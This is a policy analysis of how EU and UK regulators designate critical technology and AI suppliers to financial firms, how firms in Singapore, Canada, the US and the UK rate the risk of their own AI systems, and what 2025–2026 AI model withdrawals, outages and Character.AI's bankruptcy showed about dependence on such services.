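A regulator who wants to designate an AI supplier would first have to decide whether to assess only the impact of a failure or also its likelihood. To assess impact alone for Company A, the regulator would have to show how many emergency calls depend on its software and how long the hospitals would need to return to manual dispatch. If the regulator's published criteria also mentioned the likelihood of failure, the company's lawyers could demand evidence that the software was likely to break down, and a supplier with five years of reliable service would have a strong case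 against designation.

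## Naming critical technology suppliers to finance in the EU and UK

The EU and Britain have created powers to designate technology suppliers to finance. Both legal tests concern what would happen if a supplier's services failed. Neither requires an estimate of how likely that is, which avoids one of the problems that undid MetLife's designation. The EU named its first 19 suppliers in November 2025, and Britain named its first four in July 2026. Neither list included a company whose main business is developing AI models.

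The EU can name critical suppliers under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, exchanges and most other financial firms. The act covers suppliers of digital services in general, so a bank's contract for an AI model comes under the same rules as its contract for data storage.

### From contract registers to a shortlist

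Each financial firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and mark those that support a "critical or important function", roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or interrupt its services. National supervisors collect the registers and pass the information to three EU authorities, one each for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets.

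The authorities ran a trial in 2024 to see whether firms could produce usable registers. Of the nearly 1,000 registers they analysed, 6.5% passed all 116 data-quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five checks, so many firms needed only to correct their registers. But even a few missing entries can matter when a supplier is close to a threshold.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) divides the assessment into two stages. A supplier must pass every numerical test in the first stage before the authorities examine it more closely in the second.

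| Criterion in DORA | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a large failure | In at least one category of financial firm, the supplier serves 10% of the firms, and its clients hold 10% of the assets | How badly clients would suffer if the service stopped; shared reliance on the same subcontractors |
| Importance of the clients | Clients include enough systemically important banks and enough systemically important firms of other kinds | How far these clients depend on one another |
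| Reliance for critical functions | No separate test, because the other counts include only services that support such functions | Whether the service itself is critical to clients' activities |
| Substitutability | In at least one category, 10% of firms have no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move | Why real alternatives are lacking, such as few competitors or proprietary technology |

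To pass the second row's test, a supplier must serve one globally systemic bank, three banks that matter to their national economies, or one such bank with a national score above 3,000. It must also serve either one systemic exchange, clearing house or similar institution, or three other systemic firms that are not banks. Read literally, this could exclude a supplier of credit-scoring AI used by every large European bank but by nobody else.

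The substitutability test is strict because its 10% threshold is a share of all the firms in a category, not of the supplier's clients. Suppose the EU has 2,000 insurers and Company D's model supports critical functions at 240 of them, or 12%, which is enough for the first count. To pass the substitutability test, 200 insurers, five-sixths of Company D's customers, must have no alternative or find it highly difficult to move. If only 150 were in that position, Company D would fail the test even if they included the largest insurers in Europe.

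No test depends on the supplier's size. A 12-person company could be critical if enough large financial firms relied on it, although few companies that small are likely to have a wide enough range of clients. DORA also exempts suppliers that work in only one EU country and serve only financial firms active solely in that country. A supplier that every small savings bank in one country depended on would therefore be left to national supervisors.

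### What designation changes

After the assessment, the authorities tell the supplier the result, and the supplier has six weeks to send a reasoned reply. ESMA, the securities markets authority, describes this as the supplier's right to be heard in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). If the authorities then designate the supplier, oversight starts within a month of the final notice, and the supplier must tell its financial clients about the designation.

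One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. DORA requires the overseer to assess how the supplier keeps its services secure and available, plans for recovery, reports incidents and lets clients move their data elsewhere. The overseer writes a plan for each supplier every year. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, including to how the supplier installs updates or uses subcontractors.

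A supplier can be fined for withholding documents, obstructing an inspection or failing to report on its remedies, but not for rejecting a recommendation. The fine is up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day it doesn't comply, for at most six months. For Company D, with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be up to about $550,000 a day and $100 million in total. A supplier that rejects a recommendation must explain why, and national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service.

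That sanction would be hard to use against a supplier that is critical because its clients can't easily leave. A supervisor who ordered 50 banks to stop using their main cloud service could cause the disruption that oversight is meant to prevent. The threat would probably be credible only if the sanction allowed a long transition period or restricted new business instead of existing services.

The overseer also has limited power outside Europe. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months for its financial clients to keep using it, but the overseer can inspect an office in Seattle, for example, only if the company consents and the American authorities do not object. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud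 providers could still be limited.

### The first 19 suppliers

The list published on November 18, 2025 contains several kinds of company.

| Main business | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud services and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, FIS, LSEG Data and Risk |
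| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |

All 19 are large companies or belong to large groups, the smallest of which employ thousands of people. A size threshold for technology companies would therefore have covered all of them. It would also have covered Apple and Meta, which aren't on the list even though they are far larger than most of the companies that are. Measuring dependency avoided that over-inclusion. It is unclear whether measuring dependency also finds critical companies that a size threshold would miss, because the first list contains no small supplier.

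The list goes well beyond cloud computing. It includes Colt, a network provider, because banks need a working network to reach their cloud providers. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which run data centres where other suppliers keep their equipment. The registers were useful because a regulator starting from a list of famous technology companies might have missed Colt.

Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a collection of views from a European forum on financial regulation, includes a statement that EU oversight had been "fully operational since January 2026". It is too early to tell whether suppliers have become more reliable. The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of ICT failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

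### Would the criteria catch CrowdStrike?

On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies apart from Microsoft, including more than $1 billion for banks.

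CrowdStrike is not on the EU's list or among the first four suppliers that Britain named. The EU authorities don't publish their reasons for leaving a company out, but judging by the criteria, CrowdStrike may well have passed the tests on clients and assets, because it had many large financial clients. It more likely failed on substitutability, because several other companies, including Microsoft, sell similar protection. A bank could replace CrowdStrike in a planned project over some months.

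Being able to switch to a rival product didn't help customers on the morning of the outage, because their computers wouldn't start. Silicon Valley Bank's clients had been in a similar position when their accounts were frozen. DORA's first-stage test of substitutability measures whether a firm can leave a supplier. That makes it a good test of bargaining power and of what would happen if the supplier went bankrupt, but of little use for judging the effects of a fault that reaches thousands of customers within an hour.

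A supplier has to pass every first-stage test, so a high score for sudden damage can't make up for a low score on switching. The authorities could fix this by adding a separate route for suppliers that can change or disable software at many financial firms at once. But that route might bring in many ordinary software companies, since automatic updates are common. Requiring a minimum share of systemic clients would keep the number down.

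If the authorities had designated CrowdStrike before July 2024, they could at least have examined how it rolled out updates, which is one of the subjects on which DORA lets an overseer make recommendations. If a faulty update goes to a small group of computers first, it will crash only those, provided someone is monitoring them and stops the roll-out. It is unclear whether the overseer would have thought to ask about this particular kind of update.

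### Britain's test and its slow start

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the UK Treasury may designate a supplier if it thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much those services matter to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them, but Britain has no equivalent of the 10% tests. The reference to confidence makes the test broad. A supplier might qualify if an outage could stop customers from seeing their balances for two days, even if no bank would lose money.

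The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) usually recommend which suppliers the Treasury should designate. They consider the materiality of the services, concentration, and other features that could spread the damage, such as how hard the supplier is to replace. The Treasury can also designate a supplier without a recommendation, according to the FCA, and can remove one from the list.

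Parliament passed the Act in June 2023. The regulators began consulting on their rules that December, published the final version in November 2024 and brought it into force in January 2025. The rules applied to no suppliers for the next 18 months because the Treasury had not designated any. Oversight of companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups began on July 13, 2026.

The EU took almost as long. It adopted DORA in December 2022 and published its first list 35 months later, so using numerical tests was not noticeably faster than relying on British ministers' judgement. Both spent much of that time writing detailed rules, and the EU also spent time collecting registers, so later designations should take less time. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that Britain added five suppliers on November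 17, taking its total to nine.

Designated suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate openly with regulators and client firms, especially during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. The detailed rules also require them to map what each service depends on, test whether they could keep it running through a severe disruption, and give the regulators a written self-assessment. Oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK financial firms, so it excludes Amazon's online shop and any cloud service that only hospitals use.

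An AI model can always be available and still give bad answers about who should get a loan. Because British oversight of the supplier focuses on resilience, it would mainly concern outages and security, leaving the loan decisions to the rules for banks. DORA gives the EU overseer slightly more scope because it lists the quality of a service along with its security and availability.

### The dispute over AI developers

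In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which examines the work of the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. The Committee criticised their approach as too passive and noted that Britain had not yet used its power to designate suppliers. It wanted the Treasury to use that power by the end of the year to designate the major AI and cloud providers that are critical to finance. The Treasury and the regulators replied in April, and the first designations followed in July.

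The Treasury has largely done what the Committee asked on cloud services, but the result on AI is less clear. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply AI as well as storage and computing, so some of the AI that British banks use may already come from a service that regulators oversee. But the July announcement described the first four suppliers as cloud and technology companies, and BlackRock and Bloomberg, the best known of the November additions, sell data and investment software. The Treasury apparently has not yet named a specialist AI developer.

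At a Paris conference on DORA on December 2, 2026, EU officials said they considered dedicated AI developers likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) similarly reports that DORA could "eventually" reach such companies. Marc Andries, who directs joint oversight under DORA, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining the framework. The officials set no timetable and announced no designations, so companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI remain outside the framework.

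Under DORA, any supplier that isn't on the list can apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months. A developer might reasonably apply because it prefers one well-informed overseer to similar questions from hundreds of banks, although those banks would still have to do their own checks. It might also hope that cautious clients will find an overseen supplier reassuring.

The argument for designating developers soon is that banks are using AI for more of their work and rely on a few companies for the models. A fault in one model could then affect fraud checks, customer service and software development at many banks on the same day. Waiting until the dependency is obvious would mean the overseer has to learn how the supplier works during its first serious failure.

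There is also a case for waiting to name AI developers. DORA counts only services that support critical or important functions, so a tool that summarises meetings wouldn't count even if every bank in Europe used it. A bank can also change the model behind a well-designed program much more easily than it can move 20 years of customer data between clouds. It would still have to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and check that the new model doesn't treat customers differently, which might take weeks for a chatbot and far longer for credit decisions. As with CrowdStrike, if AI developers fall short of the current tests, it will probably be because they can be replaced rather than because of the number or importance of their clients.

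For now, the authorities are mostly approaching AI developers through their customers, the financial firms. On July 31, 2026, the three EU authorities issued a statement on the technology risks of frontier AI. The statement sets expectations for financial firms and creates no new legal obligations for developers, according to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin. Goodwin still expects banks to ask developers more detailed questions about how models are governed, how they fail and which subcontractors they need.

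This approach works best when the bank has bargaining power. A large bank can probably get a developer to answer a long questionnaire and accept an audit, but a payment company with 30 employees may have to accept the standard contract or go without the service. Direct oversight would help small clients more, because the overseer's demands don't depend on how much business a client brings the developer.

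### AI hidden behind another supplier

Many financial firms buy AI indirectly, for example in fraud software from a vendor that uses another company's model. Suppose again that the EU has 2,000 insurers. Ten vendors each sell claims software to a different 30 of them, and all ten rely on Company D's model. Each vendor supplies only 1.5% of the insurers, so the authorities will see that 15% depend on Company D only if insurers list it as a subcontractor in their registers. If fewer than 200 do, its recorded share stays below 10%.

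DORA does provide for this problem by counting reliance "directly or indirectly, through subcontracting arrangements". The European Commission wanted the authorities to assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate, and firms must record the subcontractors that effectively underpin services for critical functions. This is better than the test for critical suppliers in the British cybersecurity Bill, which covers only direct supply to the regulated organisation.

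Insurers can find it hard to identify the AI models behind a vendor's product. The vendor may switch models within a week, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, and the insurer may know only that the product "uses AI". The insurer's contract can require the vendor to disclose each model, and DORA requires firms to consider whether a long chain of subcontractors will stop them from monitoring the service. But an annual register will still be a poor record of a supply chain that changes weekly.

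Overseers can also require a designated cloud company to provide information about the businesses to which it has outsourced work. If many banks use the same developer's models through Amazon or Microsoft, this information could reveal a concentration that the banks' own registers don't show. It wouldn't reveal models that vendors buy directly from developers outside those clouds.

The European Central Bank has advised financial firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and to prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. This is good advice, but a bank has to know which model each product relies on before it counts a second product as a fallback. Two fraud-detection programs from different vendors are not real alternatives if both use the same model.

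### Late oversight and the appearance of approval

A supplier must already have important clients before it can be designated, so designation comes after dependence. The EU's yearly cycle adds to the delay. In 2025 the authorities collected registers by the end of April and published the list in mid-November. If many banks adopted a new model in early 2027, just after that year's registers closed, the contracts would first appear in the 2028 registers, and at the 2025 pace the developer would be designated in November 2028. In *One year into DORA application*, IBM says it expects the authorities to reassess suppliers using 2026 data. IBM has an interest in the outcome because it is one of the 19 suppliers on the 2025 list.

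The Treasury has no such cycle and could designate a fast-growing developer as soon as it had enough evidence, though the first three years of the British regime suggest it might not act quickly. A developer can shorten the wait in the EU by applying to the authorities, but the companies most willing to apply may not be those that most need oversight.

Regulators respond to both delays by saying that protection starts before a supplier is designated. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a financial firm covered by DORA must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would be relying too heavily on a supplier it already uses. It must also have a tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its own clients. These duties apply from the first contract, even if the firm is the supplier's only financial client.

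They can't fully replace oversight of the supplier, because each firm sees mainly its own position. Forty banks can each reasonably decide that Company D has the best model and that the same rival could replace it in an emergency. If Company D then fails, all 40 will turn to that rival on the same day, and it may not have the computing capacity to serve them. DORA's substitutability test mentions "required capacity" for this reason, but someone has to add up the demand from all the banks' exit plans to find out whether that capacity exists.

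Another worry is that banks will treat designation as a seal of approval and check the supplier less carefully. Suppliers may encourage this. According to Eurofi, an industry speaker at a March 2026 seminar said that designation recognises the systemic importance of a supplier's services. That is accurate, but banks could mistake it for an endorsement if they heard it in a sales presentation. Regulators designate a company because its failure would be dangerous, whether or not it is well run.

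The FCA answers that designation "is not the same as authorisation", the permission a bank needs to operate. The British rules also forbid suppliers from suggesting that regulators have endorsed them. Both regimes leave financial firms responsible for choosing and monitoring their suppliers. If Amazon's cloud fails and a bank's payments stop, the bank can't defend itself by pointing out that regulators were overseeing Amazon.

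That responsibility includes deciding which functions are critical. If 100 banks use Company D's model to help assess loans but classify the tool as a minor aid to staff, none of them counts toward Company D's share in the first stage of the EU assessment. Supervisors can challenge a bank's classification, but they would first have to notice how much its loan officers rely on the tool.

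## How financial firms rate their own AI systems

Under recent guidance in several countries, financial firms also rate each of their AI systems by how much it matters and how much could go wrong, and the rating determines how thoroughly the firm should test and supervise it. These duties fall on the deployer. A bank can have heavy duties for one system and almost none for another, even if both come from the same supplier.

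### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, as Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines are supervisory expectations rather than law, so ignoring them is not an offence. However, MAS can count this against a firm when judging how well it manages its risks.

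The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management systems, which include rating, apply from October 2027. The parts on life cycle controls, staff and technology apply from October 2028. The draft had offered only a 12-month transition, according to Techgoondu (2025). Starting with ratings makes sense because firms need them to choose matching controls. But a firm could rate a system high in 2027 and run it for another year before MAS expects the full controls.

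Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, a summary of the November 2025 draft, describes how the rating works. A firm chooses its own method, which must cover at least three things:

- **Impact** is the harm to the firm, its customers or others if the system goes wrong.
- **Complexity** depends on the technology and on how new its use is.
- **Reliance** is how far the firm depends on the system's output, including how much the system does without a person checking.

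The firm rates the risk of each system twice, once as if the system had no controls and once with its controls in place. A credit model might be rated high risk without controls and medium risk with them because an officer reviews every refusal. A supervisor who sees both ratings can tell how much the lower one depends on the officer reviewing carefully.

Under the draft, a system's rating determined how much testing, explanation, human oversight and independent review it needed, and how closely the firm had to check AI from outside suppliers. The only separate duty for high-rated systems was to have contingency plans.

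A small firm gets no exemption based on headcount or assets. Under the draft, every firm needed at least a basic policy on AI use. A firm that had built AI into its business processes also needed a risk framework, an inventory of its AI and a rating for each use. A small firm could have simpler committees and procedures, but a high-rated system would still need thorough controls. The firm can't leave those controls to the vendor, because it remains accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Colorado's 2024 Act, by contrast, would have let many lenders with fewer than 50 employees skip the impact assessment for the same credit model.

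The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (2026) told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of responsible AI adoption. Rating every use takes work, though, even when the rating is low. A bank that spends half a day on each of 1,000 small tools needs about two years of one employee's time. It could reduce this by rating similar tools as a group.

### Two products from one supplier

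Suppose a lender in Singapore with 30 employees buys two products that run on Company D's model. One reads applicants' bank statements and recommends whether to grant a loan. The other writes notes of staff meetings. The scores below are illustrative and run from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| | Credit model | Meeting-notes tool |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | 3: applicants may wrongly lose a loan, and the lender may lose money | 1: a wrong note wastes some time |
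| Complexity | 3: nobody at the lender can trace how the model reached a recommendation | 3: the underlying model is the same |
| Reliance | 3: officers sign every decision but overrule the model only once in 200 cases | 1: people who were at the meeting can correct the notes |
| Overall rating | High | Low |

The lender might then set controls like these, which are also illustrative:

| Control | Credit model | Meeting-notes tool |
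|---|---|---|
| Entry in the inventory | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Several thousand past applications, with error rates for different groups of people | A few recorded meetings |
| Review before use | A full review by someone who did not choose the product | A short security check |
| Explanation | The main reasons for each refusal | None |
| Contingency plan | Enough trained staff to assess loans by hand | None, since staff can take their own notes |
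| Monitoring | Monthly figures on defaults, refusals and overrules | A yearly check that the use hasn't changed |

The full review could be difficult for a lender with 30 employees, because the person who chose the credit model may be the only one who understands it. The lender would probably have to pay an outsider to do it.

The overall ratings also depend on how the lender combines the three scores, so two honest firms could give the same tool different ratings. If the lender takes the highest score, the meeting-notes tool is rated high because of its complexity. If it takes the average, the tool scores 1.7, or about medium. The low rating in the table assumes the lender gives most weight to impact.

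A rating can also become outdated without any change to the software. Suppose staff start using the meeting-notes tool to summarise calls with borrowers who have missed payments, and a colleague uses the summary to decide whether to give a borrower more time to pay. Impact and reliance both rise to 3, although the supplier and the contract are the same. The yearly check might catch this several months late.

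### Canada and the United States

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and federally regulated insurers, published its final Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers models in general, including both old statistical credit scores and new language models. Firms rate each model using factors such as the size of the business it affects, its complexity, its autonomy and its effect on customers.

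In April 2026 the US banking agencies, including the Fed and the FDIC, replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. They also want banks to put more effort into the models that matter most, but they added a size threshold and excluded some of the newest technology from the new guidance.

| | Singapore | Canada (E-23) | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | All financial institutions | All federally regulated financial institutions | Banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
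| Effect of size | Procedures can be simpler | Procedures can be simpler | Smaller banks are outside the main audience unless their model risk is significant |
| AI agents | Covered | Covered if they meet the definition of a model | Outside the scope, as is generative AI |

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. The US agencies left them out because the technology is new and changing quickly. An American bank still has a general duty to manage an agent's risks, but the new guidance gives it no method for doing so. The guidance therefore covers in detail a credit formula that has hardly changed in ten years, but not an agent that can move customers' money. MAS includes agents in its guidelines and plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more advice about them, according to Tan.

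The US guidance's size threshold is less rigid than the bank thresholds that Congress set, because a bank with $5 billion in assets and many complex models may still need to follow the guidance. But the bank itself decides, at least initially, whether its model risk is significant, so a small bank that underestimates its reliance on a credit model could conclude that the guidance is barely relevant to it.

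### What British firms reported in 2026

The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in UK financial services on October 26, 2026. It shows how firms rate their systems in practice. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that 86% of respondents used AI.

Of about 100 regulated firms that completed a whole questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). All the data was self-reported. The industry has tens of thousands of regulated firms, so the percentages may not represent it as a whole.

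The main comparisons with 2024 come from Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026).

| Share of reported AI systems | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high materiality | 16% | About 7% |
| Supplied by third parties, among all systems | 33% | 39% |
| Supplied by third parties, among high-materiality systems | 35% | 53% |
| Used in operations and IT | About 22% | About 31% |

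Firms say they know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents claimed to know their own systems in depth, but only 24% said the same of third-party systems, and 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. These figures count firms, not systems, so they don't show how well firms understand the particular products they rated high. But a firm without deep knowledge of a product will struggle to score its complexity. Among respondents, 54% named applying model-risk principles to vendors' models as a governance difficulty.

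The survey also found that three companies accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, according to 凤凰网. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, 44% of model providers and 33% of data providers. The share for model providers had risen from 18% in 2022.

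These percentages are based on the number of supplier relationships, not on spending or importance. A bank that runs its payments on one cloud and stores old training videos on another has one relationship with each, so the two count equally. The 2024 survey covered only each firm's top three suppliers in each category, which may have made the market look more concentrated by leaving out smaller ones.

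### Why the share of high ratings fell

The fall from 16% to 7% in the share of high-materiality systems might mean that firms now rate themselves more leniently, or only that they have added many minor tools. Wraight reports that there were more high-materiality systems than in 2024, so the total number of reported systems must have grown to more than 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3, times its earlier level.

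If firms had reported 1,000 systems in 2024 and 2,500 in 2026, the number rated high would have risen from 160 to 175, and the number of others from 840 to 2,325. Growth in minor uses is therefore enough to explain the fall in the share rated high. The larger share of systems in operations and IT fits this explanation, because low and medium ratings were most common there in 2024.

In the same example, the number of high-rated systems from third parties would have risen from 56 to about 93, and the number built in-house would have fallen from 104 to about 82. Firms can therefore depend more on suppliers even when the share of high ratings falls.

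Firms may still have under-rated some of the 2,325 systems they didn't rate high. The share rated high also depends on how firms count systems. A bank could list an assistant that 12 departments use as one system or as 12. The ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, so the overall share could have been noticeably lower if one or two of them listed every small tool.

Supervisors could test for under-rating by re-rating a random sample of systems with low or medium ratings, without seeing the firms' answers. If they judged that 1% of the 2,325 should be rated high, the true share would be about 8%, and the growth of minor uses would remain a good explanation. If they judged that 10% should be, the true share would be about 16%. They would need to do the same with the 2024 systems, because firms may have been just as lenient then.

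Following individual systems from one survey to the next would also help. A firm that lowered a system's rating without changing the system's use or controls would need to explain why. Incident records could provide another check, since a low rating is doubtful for a system that has already stopped payments or wrongly refused hundreds of loans.

### What a firm can judge about itself

A good reason to let financial firms rate their own AI systems is that they can see how their staff use them. Company D doesn't know whether a lender's officers read its model's recommendations carefully or approve them in ten seconds. A supervisor could find out by visiting the lender, but couldn't do this for every system at every firm. The lender's own managers can check how often officers overrule the model and whether anyone still knows how to assess a loan without it.

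The same managers have a reason to choose a low rating. A high one can delay a product by months for testing and review, and the team that wants the product may also fill in the form. Potential losses give them a reason to choose a higher rating, but mostly where the firm itself would bear those losses. A lender soon notices if its model approves people who don't repay, but it may never notice the good applicants the model refused, because they borrow elsewhere or give up.

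The definition of materiality can add to this bias. In the 2024 survey, the Bank of England told firms they could consider the number of customers affected, a model's importance to business decisions, and its potential effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. A system that wrongly refuses 400 loans could seriously harm the applicants but still look minor to a bank with ten million customers.

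New York City's hiring law shows how badly self-classification can work when outsiders can't tell who has decided that the law doesn't apply. MAS's approach should work better because firms must also list low-rated systems in their inventory, so a supervisor can pick one and ask how the firm rated it. Published cases could also make ratings more consistent. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, and a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other organisations helped MAS write a handbook with case studies.

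Even an honest and careful firm can't see how far its competitors depend on the same supplier. Suppose 12 banks use one company's fraud filter, and each rates its impact as medium because a customer whose card it wrongly blocks can usually pay with a card from another bank. Each rating is sensible for that bank alone, but if a faulty update makes the filter block cards at all 12 banks at once, many customers will have no working card.

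In its draft, MAS asked firms to review the combined risk of all their AI, but each firm can do that only for its own systems. Designating critical suppliers partly addresses this gap. In its response to the Treasury Committee, the Bank of England also described work by a group of regulators and companies on the risks of firms relying on the same model providers. Firms expect the problem to grow. According to Wraight, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern in 2026, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years.

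Supervisors could find some of these shared dependencies by combining firms' inventories, if the inventories list both the vendors and the models used in the vendors' products.

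## What happened when AI services were withdrawn or failed

A firm that rates its reliance on an AI system is predicting what would happen without it. A few events in 2025 and 2026 made it possible to check such predictions. In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. That October, Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went bankrupt and warned that it might close. Several AI services also failed for hours at a time.

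### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that within hours, Anthropic's website listed one of its newest models as unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

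Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government has not published the order, which makes the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

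Nobody seems to have published figures on what deployers did next. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not say how many functions stopped, how many customers switched to another model, or what switching cost them. If ambulance dispatch or card payments had failed for 19 days, somebody would almost certainly have reported it, so the absence of such reports is some evidence against severe dependence on these two models. It is much weaker evidence against smaller problems, such as a week of repeated testing or a month of slightly worse answers.

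It is also weak evidence about models in general, because these two were unusually easy to do without. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos because of cybersecurity fears. All of Anthropic's other models kept working, so most deployers could presumably go back to whichever Anthropic model they had used the week before.

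Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Even if that many people could use Fable 5, few could have come to depend on it in three days. A regulator who judged dependence by the number of users would still have rated the model as extremely important.

The withdrawal of a model that deployers had used for two years would be a better test. Suppose a bank uses such a model to help assess loans. An engineer might connect a rival model in an afternoon and run 5,000 old applications through it by the next morning. If the two models disagree on 300 of them, an independent reviewer has to find out why, which might take three weeks. Until then, the bank must assess loans by hand or use a model that nobody has reviewed. A programmer who uses the same model to write code can switch that afternoon, so how hard a model is to replace depends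 on what it is used for.

Whether a fallback works also depends on why the service was withdrawn. In June, a second American developer would have been a good fallback because the order named only Anthropic's models. An order covering all advanced American models would have removed both the original and the fallback, at least for customers abroad. Company A is better protected against this kind of loss because it uses an open-weight model. If it keeps a copy on machines it controls, the developer can't switch the model off.

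### Outages at AI providers

Breakdowns interrupt AI services much more often than government orders do, and usually for much less time. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, through which other companies use its models, returned errors for more than ten hours. According to OpenAI's incident report, a routine update to the operating system on its servers cut off network access to many of the processors that run its models.

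On November 18, 2025, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude became unreachable for many users because of a failure at Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Cloudflare had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file it used to detect bots, and software across its network crashed when it tried to load the file. According to the company's *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, failures began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were back to normal at 17:06.

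A deployer who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could therefore have lost both at once, although competing companies run them. A backup has to be independent in its network providers too, and few customers know which network companies their AI suppliers use. A bank that reached the same models through a large cloud company, without going through Cloudflare, might have noticed nothing.

Neither company's report measures what customers had to stop doing or documents harm to a critical function. Providers can count failed requests, but they can't see whether a failure delayed a patient's treatment or something minor, such as a photo caption. NHS England could publish weekly counts of postponed operations after the attack on Synnovis because hospitals already recorded them. To learn as much about an AI outage, an authority would have to ask deployers which tasks stopped, how long staff needed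 to take them over, and what went wrong in the meantime.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI had many users but not much money. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) cites a court filing that says the platform had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it. Revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of the chief executive's declaration. That is about $64 million a year, or 44 cents a month for each current user.

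Few of the size thresholds in AI law would have covered such a company. Its peak revenue was about an eighth of the $500 million that makes a frontier developer "large" in California. To save money, it had also stopped developing its own foundation models and begun adapting open-weight ones. The heaviest platform duties begin at 45 million EU users, and its worldwide audience was barely a quarter of that.

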